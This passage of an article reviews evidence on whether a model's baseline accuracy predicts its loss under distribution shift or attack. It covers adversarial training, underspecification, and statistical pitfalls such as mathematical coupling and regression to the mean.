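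If robustness lowers accuracy because data are scarce, unlabelled data might reduce the drop. Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, in which a standard network labels a large set of unlabelled images and a second network then trains adversarially on those images together with the original ones. They prove that this method eliminates the drop for linear regression without noise. For CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 unlabelled images and compared networks of the same architecture.

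| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Self-training improved both scores for both methods, and cut the accuracy lost to ordinary adversarial training from 7.9 points to 3.4. But a standard network that also learned from the unlabelled images reached 96.4%, so the loss was 4.6 points when both networks used the same data.

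Whether robustness lowers accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts of position, accuracy under those changes rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. A rotated image is still a plausible photograph, which may be why learning to recognise it doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy.

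### The cost in 2026

Theory has not settled whether robustness inherently reduces accuracy, and recent results depend on their assumptions. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider classifiers that can draw any boundary between two classes. They prove that resisting attacks of size ε moves the boundary from the ideal one by at most order ε, or order √ε if the ideal boundary is less regular, so the loss vanishes as the attack gets smaller. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a much more restricted model, which learns to classify normally distributed data from examples in its input. Except in a special case, adversarial training lowers this model's standard accuracy by a fixed amount that even unlimited data can't remove.

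In practice the cost on CIFAR-10 has become small, at least for the best models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores models under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 list included these four, with the loss in percentage points:

| Model | Unaltered | Attacked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.8 |
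| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.1 |
| Adversarial training, 2023 (WideResNet-28-10) | 93.69% | 63.89% | 29.8 |
| Top of the list, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 |

The first and third models have the same architecture and differ by 1.1 points on unaltered images. This gap somewhat understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the robust model also trained on 10 million synthetic images. Even the top model, which used 300 million, loses 20 points under attack, and no model had overtaken it since 2024. Another entry combines a robust network with a second, more accurate one. It reaches 95.23% on unaltered images and 68.06% under attack, beating the standard model in the table on both.

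Robust models still lose a lot of accuracy on harder datasets. Bunzel puts them an average of 8.5 points below standard models of similar architecture on ImageNet and 17.5 points below on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten. About half of his comparisons across all datasets use a related architecture because no one has published the accuracy of the exact one. The ten exact matches on CIFAR-100 give an average difference of 14.0 points. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has 75.22% accuracy on unaltered images and 42.66% under attack.

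These drops in accuracy come from changing how a model is trained, so they don't show that existing models with higher baselines lose more. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, the 2018 model has a lower baseline than the top model and loses about twice as many points. But a high baseline doesn't guarantee a small loss, since a 2019 model falls from 92.80% on unaltered images to 29.35% under attack. The list also isn't a fair sample of classifiers in general, because researchers submit models designed to do well under attack.

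### Medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) looked for Tsipras and colleagues' weak features in medical data. They used five sets of small images from the MedMNIST collection: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound. For each set, they trained a standard network, then altered the training images very slightly so that this network assigned them to randomly chosen classes. They relabelled each altered image with its new class and trained a second network on the relabelled images.

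The altered images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled to a radiologist. Only the pattern introduced by the tiny alterations consistently linked image to label. The second network still achieved a balanced accuracy of 59.2% on the original tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on the original X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy averages over classes so that common ones don't dominate. The fragile patterns therefore carry information about the diagnosis, as the theory requires.

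Mouton and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES, which discourages the use of such patterns. The standard networks scored almost zero under AutoAttack. The robust ones kept most of their balanced accuracy:

| Images | Robust network, unaltered | Robust network, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| Retinal scans | 72.60% | 59.00% |
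| CT slices | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

This robustness cost between 2 and 12 points on unaltered images. The standard network scored 88.55% on tissue slides and 82.90% on retinal scans.

The more telling test used non-adversarial changes such as blur, noise and altered contrast. On corrupted tissue slides, the standard network fell to 24.89% and the robust one to 45.78%. On corrupted retinal scans, they fell to 27.72% and 60.90%. The standard network had the higher baseline on both datasets but lost more and ended lower, so choosing by baseline would have meant picking the worse network for corrupted images. The robust network did better on four of the five datasets, all except chest X-rays. Mouton and colleagues repeated the comparison with AUROC, averaged over the classes, and found the same overall trends.

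These results come from one architecture trained in two ways, so they again concern a trade-off in training. The corruptions were artificial, and the standard networks were not trained on corrupted images, though such training might have closed much of the gap. Mouton and colleagues did not test images from other hospitals. Taori and colleagues had found that resistance to attack carried over poorly to natural changes in ordinary photographs.

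### Falling patterns under natural shifts

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that a higher baseline can go with a lower score after a natural shift too, and that earlier researchers missed this because of the models they chose. This is a stronger claim than saying that better models lose more. It means that b is negative in the line shifted = a + b × baseline, so the order of the models reverses.

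Their main evidence comes from Camelyon17, the tumour dataset on which Miller and colleagues found only a weak relation. They started with ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each network, a linear classifier that turns the network's features into a decision, and did so from ten random starts. They saved a copy after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models in total.

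Retraining in the ordinary way tends to produce similar classifiers, so Teney and colleagues also used a method that forces them apart. It trains 24 linear classifiers at once on the same frozen features h, and minimises

classification loss + λ × Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h),

where the sum runs over all training images and all pairs of classifiers. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) shows which features most affect the output of classifier i. When two classifiers depend on the same features, their gradients point the same way and the product is large, so the second term pushes each classifier towards features that the others don't use. With λ set to 10, the method produced 24,000 further models.

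Teney and colleagues then plotted accuracy at the new hospital against accuracy at the original hospitals, separately for each of the ten networks. Among the ordinarily retrained classifiers, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy at the original hospitals rose. The number of passes through the data explained most of this trend, and the differences in baseline were so small that some of the patterns are visible only when the plots are enlarged. The diverse classifiers covered a much wider range and showed the relationship more clearly. The two accuracies rose together at lower baselines, but beyond a certain point, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the original hospitals kept rising.

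Teney and colleagues base their argument about biased sampling on a second plot of the same data, which shows all ten networks together but only the ordinarily retrained classifiers that had made all ten passes. The falling patterns disappeared, leaving a vertical band in which baselines were nearly equal and accuracy at the new hospital varied widely. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) had reported the same kind of band for this dataset in a large study that found no falling trend anywhere. Pooling the networks hides the falling pattern because their overall accuracy at the new hospital differs, and the fixed training length removes most of the variation within each network.

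Teney and colleagues argue that testing many architectures doesn't solve this problem, because different architectures often learn similar features. Selecting only the models with the highest baseline scores makes it worse, because this discards any model with a slightly lower baseline but a better score on new data. They cite a benchmark whose creators tuned every model for its baseline, obtained 98% to 99% each time, and then reported no correlation between baseline and shifted scores. A correlation was unlikely to show up in such a narrow range of baselines.

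They looked for the same patterns in five more datasets, without the diversity method. They trained standard models with several common techniques, such as balancing the classes or blending pairs of training examples. They used ten random starts for each and plotted the results after every pass through the data. Four of the five datasets showed an inverse pattern to some extent.

| Dataset | Change | Pattern |
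|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of research papers, sorted into 172 subjects | Different period | Clear trade-off within and between training methods |
| Waterbirds, two kinds of bird on two kinds of background | Link between bird and background reversed | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments, toxic and non-toxic online comments | Score on the worst-performing group | Pronounced with full retraining, minimal when only the last layer changes |
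| Yearbook portraits, classified as male or female | Different period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
| Hospital records, to predict readmission | Different period | Mostly rising |

Only two of the five datasets, waterbirds and the abstracts, show a strong inverse pattern. Waterbirds is artificial, and its designers reversed the background, so a model that uses the background will do better on the original data and worse on the new data. The abstracts are better evidence because only the date changed.

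Teney and colleagues show that inverse patterns occur in real data, but not how common they are. They plot the patterns without reporting correlation coefficients, so their results can't be compared numerically with the R² values of Miller and colleagues. Many of the plotted points are also successive stages of one training run, or classifiers pushed towards features that ordinary training would have ignored. The results are therefore more relevant to deciding when to stop training a model than to choosing between finished models.

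Biased sampling can't explain all the straight lines, since Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models differed widely in method and training length and still fell on one line. The criticism about biased sampling is strongest where all the baselines are high and close together, as on Camelyon17.

People training a model usually keep the version with the best baseline score, which can discard a version that does better on shifted data. On the research abstracts and on waterbirds, the version that scored best on the original data was generally not the one that scored best on the new data. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several datasets instead. They don't regard the falling part of the curve as a fixed limit, because the best published methods for Camelyon17 build in additional knowledge of the task and exceed both the highest baseline accuracy and the highest shifted accuracy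 in their experiments.

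## The view that the baseline score says little by itself

Baseline and shifted scores rise together on CIFAR-10, show no clear pattern on Camelyon17 and partly move in opposite directions on waterbirds. According to the third view, these results differ because the relation between the two scores depends on the dataset and on what changes in it, and no general rule lets a user infer the loss from the baseline alone.

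### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, examined more than 31,000 image classifiers. They took nine network architectures already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on data from 36 datasets covering ten tasks. Datasets within a task have the same classes but differ in something else, such as drawing style or camera location. Fine-tuning on one dataset and testing on another from the same task gave 172 pairs of original and new data.

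For each pair of datasets, Wenzel and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the original data. They found four typical patterns, and a network's baseline accuracy means something different in each.

When a rising line relates baseline accuracy to accuracy under shift, anyone who knows the line can use a model's baseline to estimate both its new accuracy and its loss.

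When the networks' points fall on a vertical line, their baselines are nearly the same, usually close to 100%, but their accuracy on the new data varies. The baseline then doesn't predict accuracy on the new data, and the network that loses the least accuracy is the one with the highest accuracy on that data.

If networks score near zero on the new data whatever their baseline accuracy, nothing they learned carries over. The baseline then doesn't help predict the new accuracy, and the loss is nearly equal to the baseline. A network that fell from 90% to 3% would lose more than one that fell from 70% to 3%, but both would be useless on the new data. For AUROC, the corresponding floor would be 0.5.

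When a plot of baseline accuracy against accuracy under shift shows no pattern, both accuracies vary and neither predicts the other. A network with a baseline accuracy of 85% may do better or worse under shift than one with a baseline of 75%.

The pattern depended mainly on the task. The table shows DeiT's average accuracies on seven of the ten tasks. DeiT had the lowest average error of the architectures on both the original and the new data.

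| Task | What differs between datasets | Original data | New data | Loss (points) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 86.9% | 65.9% | 21.0 | Rising |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from quick drawings to photographs | 68.4% | 29.7% | 38.7 | Rising |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 72.5% | 71.1% | 1.4 | Rising |
| PACS | Paintings, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 96.7% | 66.7% | 30.0 | Rising or vertical |
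| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 88.2% | 67.2% | 21.0 | Rising or vertical |
| SVIRO | Simulated interiors of ten car models | 98.6% | 78.1% | 20.5 | Vertical |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 87.3% | 33.9% | 53.4 | Flat or cloud |

DeiT's baseline score is 87% to 88% on OfficeHome, VLCS and Terra Incognita, but it loses 21 points under shift on the first two and 53 on the third. On iWildCam it starts much lower and loses almost nothing. iWildCam and Terra Incognita both test wildlife photographs from new camera locations, so the loss can differ greatly even between two shifts of the same kind.

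Architecture alone also doesn't determine whether accuracies follow a straight line. The nine pretrained networks' accuracies followed an almost perfect line on altered versions of ImageNet, but the same architectures produced all four patterns after fine-tuning on other data.

A vertical line could mean that the original task is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. Wenzel and colleagues reject this explanation because it implies that the same networks should do best on every new dataset, and they found the order to be largely random. Their averages by architecture look less random, since either DeiT or Swin, both transformers, had the lowest average error on new data in nine of the ten tasks. An easy original task may therefore explain part of the vertical pattern.

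### Still the best single predictor

Wenzel and colleagues don't conclude that the baseline is useless. None of their plots showed a falling trend, so they still recommend choosing the model with the highest baseline accuracy. (Teney and colleagues' objection about biased sampling applies here.)

They also compared baseline error with other measurements on the original data, such as calibration and resistance to adversarial attack. For each pair of datasets, they computed the rank correlation between a measurement and the error on the new data, which is 1 if both put the networks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Baseline error had the highest average, about 0.49. This is much weaker than the near-perfect linear relationships on CIFAR-10, and it combines tasks where baseline error predicts well with tasks where it hardly predicts at all.

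Error on artificially corrupted images came close, at 0.44, but added almost nothing to the baseline. Its correlation with the networks' distances from the fitted line, a measure similar to effective robustness, was 0.01. Accuracy on a third dataset from the same task predicted better than the baseline and did add information. Someone who can label data from even one other hospital or camera may therefore learn more from that data than from the baseline.

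These correlations concern the networks' ranking, not the size of their losses. Averaged over all tasks, ViT-B and ResNet50 had the same baseline error, 12.4%, but ViT-B lost 25.9 points and ResNet50 lost 28.3. Across the nine architectures, those with lower baseline error tended to lose slightly less. The three with the lowest error, including ViT-B, lost about 26 points each, and the other six lost between 27 and 30.

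### Equal baselines, different models

Networks on a vertical line usually differ in architecture or training settings, which might explain why they respond differently to new data. But models whose training differed only by chance can also respond very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, 100 times on the same data, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. On ordinary test questions from MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

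McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This fails when the subject and object swap, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On these questions, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%.

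The 100 models were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. On the sixth, where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The baseline score therefore did not reveal one specific weakness, which is a narrower problem than failing to predict performance on new sentences in general. AUROC might also have varied less than accuracy, because a model that answers "yes" too readily can get every question in that category wrong and still give higher scores to true implications than to false ones.

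D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this problem is widespread. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the original data. This causes trouble when those models behave differently on other data.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that every photograph has a shape feature a and a background feature b, and that in the original data both equal the label y, which is +1 or −1. A classifier with the score

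wa + (1 − w)b

has a baseline AUROC of 1 for any w between 0 and 1. If the background then reverses, so that b = −y, the score becomes (2w − 1)y. AUROC stays at 1 if w is above 0.5 and falls to 0 if w is below 0.5. The original data give no reason to prefer one value of w, so random choices in training may decide it.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the original data and the intended use. As an example of such a conflict, they cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink does improve accuracy on such images, so every well-trained model should use it and fail in the same way without it. Underspecification instead makes identically trained models fail in different ways.

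To look for such differences, they trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They then tested the networks on heavily corrupted images and on ObjectNet.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
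| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Baseline accuracy did not clearly correlate with accuracy on any of the corruptions. For ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. It was 0.47 for 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on 300 million images.

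The baseline could hardly have predicted much here, because the 50 networks' baselines differed mostly by noise. D'Amour and colleagues calculated how much the networks' ImageNet accuracies would vary if errors fell on them at random, and the actual variation was about that large. This is compatible with the tight lines that Miller and colleagues found, because those lines cover models whose baselines are often tens of points apart. A baseline can separate a weak model from a strong one without helping to choose between two strong ones.

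The random seed also explains little of the average loss. Pixelation lowered the average network's accuracy by 56 points, while the standard deviation between networks was 2.4 points. In this experiment, underspecification made it harder to predict which network would do best, but the networks' average accuracy on pixelated images was a good estimate of any one network's accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect with AUROC. They trained ten classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point. The ten AUROCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. This difference remained after they allowed for the extra noise in AUROC caused by the new-camera set's smaller size, 287 images against 3,712 (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the classifiers had almost the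 same calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

### Looking inside the model

If models with equal baselines can differ, some other measurement might tell them apart. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for one in the features that an image classifier computes just before its final decision. These features place each image at a point in a high-dimensional space, where the images of one class form a cloud. A simple measure of how many directions the cloud fills is the participation ratio,

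(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the cloud's i-th main direction. A cloud with equal variance in ten directions and none in the others has a ratio of 10. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, the ratio is close to 1.

Chou and colleagues mainly use two related markers. Effective dimension gives more weight to the parts of the clouds that matter for separating the classes. Utility falls when a network compresses its clouds without making the classes easier to separate.

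Chou and colleagues trained networks of several architectures on CIFAR-10, with baseline accuracies between 88% and 95%. They then froze the features and trained a new linear classifier on them to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100, none of which appear in CIFAR-10. Baseline accuracy predicted performance on the new classes weakly and inconsistently. Effective dimension and utility, measured only on CIFAR-10, predicted it much better, with higher values going with better performance. They suggest that a network that compresses its classes too much becomes overspecialised and relies on a small set of features that suit the original classes.

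This experiment doesn't measure how much of its original ability a network loses, because the classes are new and the final classifier is retrained. Chou and colleagues also tested the networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the classes stay the same and no retraining is needed. Baseline accuracy was the strongest predictor in that test, although it didn't always work. Whether the baseline was informative therefore depended on what changed, even for networks trained on the same data, which is good evidence for the third view.

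Chou and colleagues also applied the markers to published ImageNet models. PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, offers 20 architectures with both an older and a newer set of weights, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. On nine datasets with other classes, the newer weights did better in only 37% of comparisons. The markers gave a clear prediction for 14 architectures, and these predictions were correct in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%.

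This is less impressive than it looks, because the markers favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67%. The newer weights also came from different training recipes, which may have improved ImageNet accuracy but worsened performance on other classes. The comparison still gives a clear reason not to choose a model for a new task by its ImageNet accuracy.

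Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, try to predict the loss without running the model on any data. They use statistics of a model's weight matrices, such as the stable rank,

Σσᵢ² / σ²ₘₐₓ,

where the singular values σᵢ measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. The stable rank is close to 1 when one direction dominates and larger when many contribute.

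Bae and colleagues tested 116 models for seven kinds of data, including text, images and proteins. Across all the models, the best single statistic had a correlation of only 0.245 with the loss of accuracy. When they divided the models into 15 groups by architecture and training method and chose the best statistic for each group, the average strength of the correlation rose to 0.824, but its direction differed between groups. A higher average stable rank correlated with a larger loss among BERT and similar text models (0.81) and with a smaller loss among protein models of the same general design (−0.89).

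The 0.824 figure probably overstates how well the method predicts, because each group has only 5 to 16 models and choosing among several statistics makes a strong correlation by luck more likely. With five models, even a single statistic would by chance reach a rank correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, about 13% of the time. The number of parameters, a much simpler measure, averaged 0.686 and did as well or better in six of the 15 groups. Bae and colleagues recorded predictions for three new model families before testing them and got the direction right each time, but two of these tests compared only two models.

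They also tried to reduce the loss directly by keeping only the 64 strongest directions in the features of 22 language models. On average, this cut the loss by 24% and retained 87.5% of the original accuracy. But with these average changes, a model that had fallen from 80% to 60% would instead fall from 70% to 54.8%. It would lose 15.2 points instead of 20, but would be less accurate on both datasets.

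### Variation between training runs

Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, report that average performance doesn't predict robustness in image classification. They call a model robust if its score varies little when they repeat the training with different random seeds. The test data stay the same, so their experiments don't measure loss under distribution shift and don't directly support the third view.

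They ran 186 experiments, each with 100 training runs. For 122 combinations of model and dataset, they compared the average error with the range, the difference between the best and worst runs. In image classification, the correlation across 28 combinations was 0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero. In time-series forecasting, which predicts quantities such as electricity load or weather, it was 0.42 across 94 combinations, so models with smaller errors also tended to vary less between runs. Some of this correlation may come from the datasets, since a series that is hard to forecast could raise both measures.

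Within a single architecture, the link can be much stronger. When Coakley and Gundersen increased a small ResNet's training on CIFAR-10 from 10 passes through the data to 200, its average accuracy rose from 75.9% to 91.2% and the range of accuracies shrank from 11.0 points to 1.2. Even after 200 passes, comparing single runs could rank two models in the wrong order if their average accuracies were less than a point apart. When baselines are that close, each model needs several training runs before its baseline is used to predict anything.

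## Is the link built into the way loss is measured?

Loss is baseline AUROC minus shifted AUROC, so models with higher baselines would lose more on average even if the two AUROCs were unrelated. A plot of loss against baseline would then slope upward and look like evidence of a trade-off between robustness and performance.

### Subtracting one score from another

Two rolls of a die show the effect if the first roll stands for a model's baseline score and the second for its shifted score. The second roll averages 3.5 whatever the first was, so the average loss after a 6 is 2.5, and the average gain after a 1 is also 2.5. Over many pairs of rolls, the correlation between the first roll and the loss is 0.71, even though the first roll has no effect on the second.

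For AUROC, let x be the baseline and y the shifted score. Suppose both have the same standard deviation σ across models, and their correlation is ρ. Then

- the covariance of x and x − y is σ² − ρσ² = (1 − ρ)σ²
- the variance of x − y is 2(1 − ρ)σ²
- the correlation of x and x − y is (1 − ρ)σ² / (σ × σ√(2(1 − ρ))) = √((1 − ρ)/2).

| Correlation between baseline and shifted AUROC | Correlation between baseline and loss |
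|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 |

Statisticians call this mathematical coupling, which Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) define in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* as one variable being part of another. It matters even when ρ is high. With 100 models and a ρ of 0.9, a correlation of 0.22 would be significant (p ≈ 0.025) under the usual test, which compares it with zero. It should instead be compared with √((1 − ρ)/2), which is also about 0.22 here.

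If the spread of scores changes, the formula needs one more quantity. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, use the variance ratio k, which here is the variance of the shifted scores divided by that of the baselines. For losses, their formula becomes

correlation = (1 − ρ√k) / √(1 + k − 2ρ√k).

When k is close to 0, the correlation is close to 1 whatever ρ is. A shift that reduced every model to an AUROC of 0.5 would produce this result, because each model's loss would be its baseline AUROC minus 0.5.

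Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023), in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, object that coupling between true values is only a matter of notation. If x is the baseline, y the shifted score and z the loss, then y = x − z, so the shifted score contains the baseline just as much as the loss does, yet nobody calls the correlation between x and y spurious for that reason. They are right that the correlation between baseline and loss is real. If x and y have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.9, a model that starts 10 points higher will on average end 9 points higher and lose 1 point more. But it would be a mistake to conclude that something about good models makes them fragile.

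### Luck in the baseline

Chong and colleagues accept that coupling is a problem when it involves measurement error. A baseline AUROC from a limited number of cases is the model's true AUROC plus some luck. That luck doesn't carry over to new cases, so good luck raises the baseline and the apparent loss by the same amount, an effect known as regression to the mean.

*A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* (Troy, 2020) gives an example with a quality-of-life questionnaire. A million patients have a true score of 50, 10,000 have 60 and 100 have 70. The questionnaire is right for 98% of them, 10 points too high for 1% and 10 points too low for 1%. Among the patients who score 60, 10,000 have a true score of 50, 9,800 have 60 and one has 70. Their true average is about 55, so they will seem to get worse at the next test even if nobody's quality of life has changed.

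Picking the best of many models makes this worse. Suppose 50 models all have a true AUROC of 0.85 and the test set gives a standard error of 0.02, roughly what you get from 200 positive and 200 negative cases. If the errors are independent, the best model will score about 0.895 on average. On a second test set from the same source, it will average 0.85, a loss of 4.5 points without any distribution shift. With ten models, the loss would be 3.1 points. Models tested on the same cases have correlated errors, so the effect is smaller in practice.

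Troy also gives a formula for a group selected because its scores lie above a cut-off. If the cut-off is a standard deviations above the mean, the expected fall is

φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)) × σ × (1 − r),

where φ is the normal density, σ is the standard deviation of the observed scores and r is the correlation between two tests under the same conditions. With σ = 0.03 and r = 0.8, the top half of a set of models would lose 0.5 points of AUROC and the top 5% would lose 1.2.

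*Beyond the Mean* (2026) finds this pattern among test questions when it compares two language models from each of two families. From the first model to the second, accuracy mostly rose on questions where it had been low and fell on questions where it had been high. Some of the changes were real, though, because regression to the mean can't explain why Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law while Qwen 3 did the reverse.

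Coupling and luck both make high baselines go with larger losses, so they can't explain why Recht and colleagues found that better models lost fewer percentage points on both rebuilt test sets. The slopes of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet imply variance ratios k of at least 2.9 and 1.2. The scores were therefore more spread out on the rebuilt test sets, whereas selection and luck would have narrowed the spread.

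### Has the spread changed?

In 1962 the statistician P. D. Oldham proposed correlating the change with the average of the two scores instead of with the baseline. For AUROC, this means correlating x − y with (x + y)/2. The covariance of x − y and x + y is σₓ² − σᵧ², so Oldham's correlation is zero exactly when the two sets of scores have the same variance. The scores usually move closer together when high-scoring models lose more and spread out when those models lose less.

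The test for a change in spread has to allow for the fact that both scores come from the same models. Yee (1987), in *Comparative precision of laboratory methods*, describes a test by E. J. G. Pitman that does this:

t = (F − 1)√(N − 2) / (2√(F(1 − r²))),

with N − 2 degrees of freedom, where F is the ratio of the two variances, r the correlation between the paired scores and N the number of pairs. Yee applies it to sodium levels in 21 blood samples, each measured by two machines. The standard deviations were 6.725 and 5.963, so F is 1.272. An ordinary F-test, which ignores the pairing, would need a ratio of 2.46 for significance. But the two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.984, and Pitman's test gives t = 2.99 (p < 0.008).

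Oldham's method can mislead when applied to AUROC under distribution shift. Chiolero and colleagues point out that the spread can grow simply because individuals change by different amounts. Suppose baselines have a standard deviation of 0.05 and losses have a standard deviation of 0.03, unrelated to the baseline. The shifted scores then vary more than the baselines, and Oldham's correlation is −0.29, so better models appear to lose less even though the true correlation between baseline and loss is zero. Losses would vary in this way if models happened to rely on different features.

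### The argument over stroke recovery

Stroke researchers have argued about the same arithmetic for years. They often measure arm function with the Fugl-Meyer score, which runs from 0 to 66. Under the proportional recovery rule, most patients regain about 70% of their lost function within three to six months, so patients who start with low scores gain the most points and the scores move closer together. One study of 146 patients reported that baseline scores explained 94% of the variance in recovery.

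In *Recovery after stroke*, Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018) argued that such figures are misleading when the baseline correlates more strongly with the change than with the final score. They reanalysed data on 30 patients, seven of whom did not fit the rule. Leaving out those seven strengthened the correlation between baseline and change from −0.49 to −0.95, but weakened the correlation between baseline and final score from 0.80 to 0.75.

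Hope and colleagues also simulated patients who all gained 33 points, up to the maximum score of 66. The correlation between baseline score and points gained was −0.90, and it was still −0.88 after they randomly shuffled the final scores among the patients.

Goldsmith and colleagues defended the rule with three datasets. The variance ratios were 0.39, 0.07 and 0.13, with all 95% confidence intervals well below 1, so the spread had shrunk more than coupling alone could explain. Because a ceiling could also shrink the spread, they fitted competing rules to 80% of the patients and predicted the final scores of the rest. Proportional recovery predicted better than constant recovery with a ceiling in all three datasets.

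But the proportional rule explained only 35% to 56% of the variation in final scores. The 35% comes from a larger version of the dataset that produced the 94% figure. The 94% and the 35% can both be right, because the rule makes the same errors whether it predicts the change or the final score from the baseline. Those errors are small compared with the wide variation in recovery but large compared with the narrow variation in final scores. Similarly, a strong correlation between baseline AUROC and loss doesn't mean that the baseline predicts the shifted AUROC well.

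Hope and colleagues treat ceilings as a source of misleading correlations, while Chong and colleagues consider them part of recovery, since patients rarely regain more than they lost. Classifiers have a floor instead, because a model can't lose ranking ability it never had. This explains why weak models often lose little, but their small losses don't show that they are robust.

### Percentages don't remove the link

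Dividing the loss by the baseline doesn't remove the built-in link between them, as Tu (2016) shows in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*. If two unrelated scores have the same mean and standard deviation, the percentage loss has a correlation of about 0.71 with the baseline, the same as the plain difference. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) uses such a relative drop for models that answer questions about images, and presents it as separating robustness from base performance.

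Tu proposes comparing coefficients of variation instead (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If every score falls by 20%, the mean and the standard deviation both fall by 20%, and the coefficient stays the same. In one of his examples, of 47 gum lesions treated by surgery, the correlation between initial depth and percentage improvement was 0.354 (p = 0.015 against zero), which looks like a greater benefit for deeper lesions. But the depths before and after surgery had a correlation of only 0.207, so the expected correlation without any real relation is √((1 − 0.207)/2) = 0.63. The observed correlation is significantly lower, so the deeper lesions actually improved by a smaller percentage.

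Measuring loss as a difference or as a percentage can also lead to opposite conclusions for language models. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", so a model had to rule out every other option and couldn't just recognise a familiar answer. On the English version of MMLU, DeepSeek-R1-70B fell from 72% to 60% and GPT-3.5-Turbo from 66% to 9%.

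Across the 16 models in their results, baseline accuracy has a correlation of +0.24 with the loss in percentage points and −0.47 with the percentage loss. Better models therefore tended to lose slightly more points but a smaller share of their accuracy. Baseline and shifted accuracy have a correlation of 0.74, so coupling alone would produce a correlation of about +0.36 with the loss in points, and the observed +0.24 is not evidence of a trade-off. Oldham's correlation is −0.15, and Pitman's test shows no clear difference in spread between the two accuracies (t = 0.59). Coupling can't explain the −0.47, because it pushes the correlation upward.

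### Floors and ceilings

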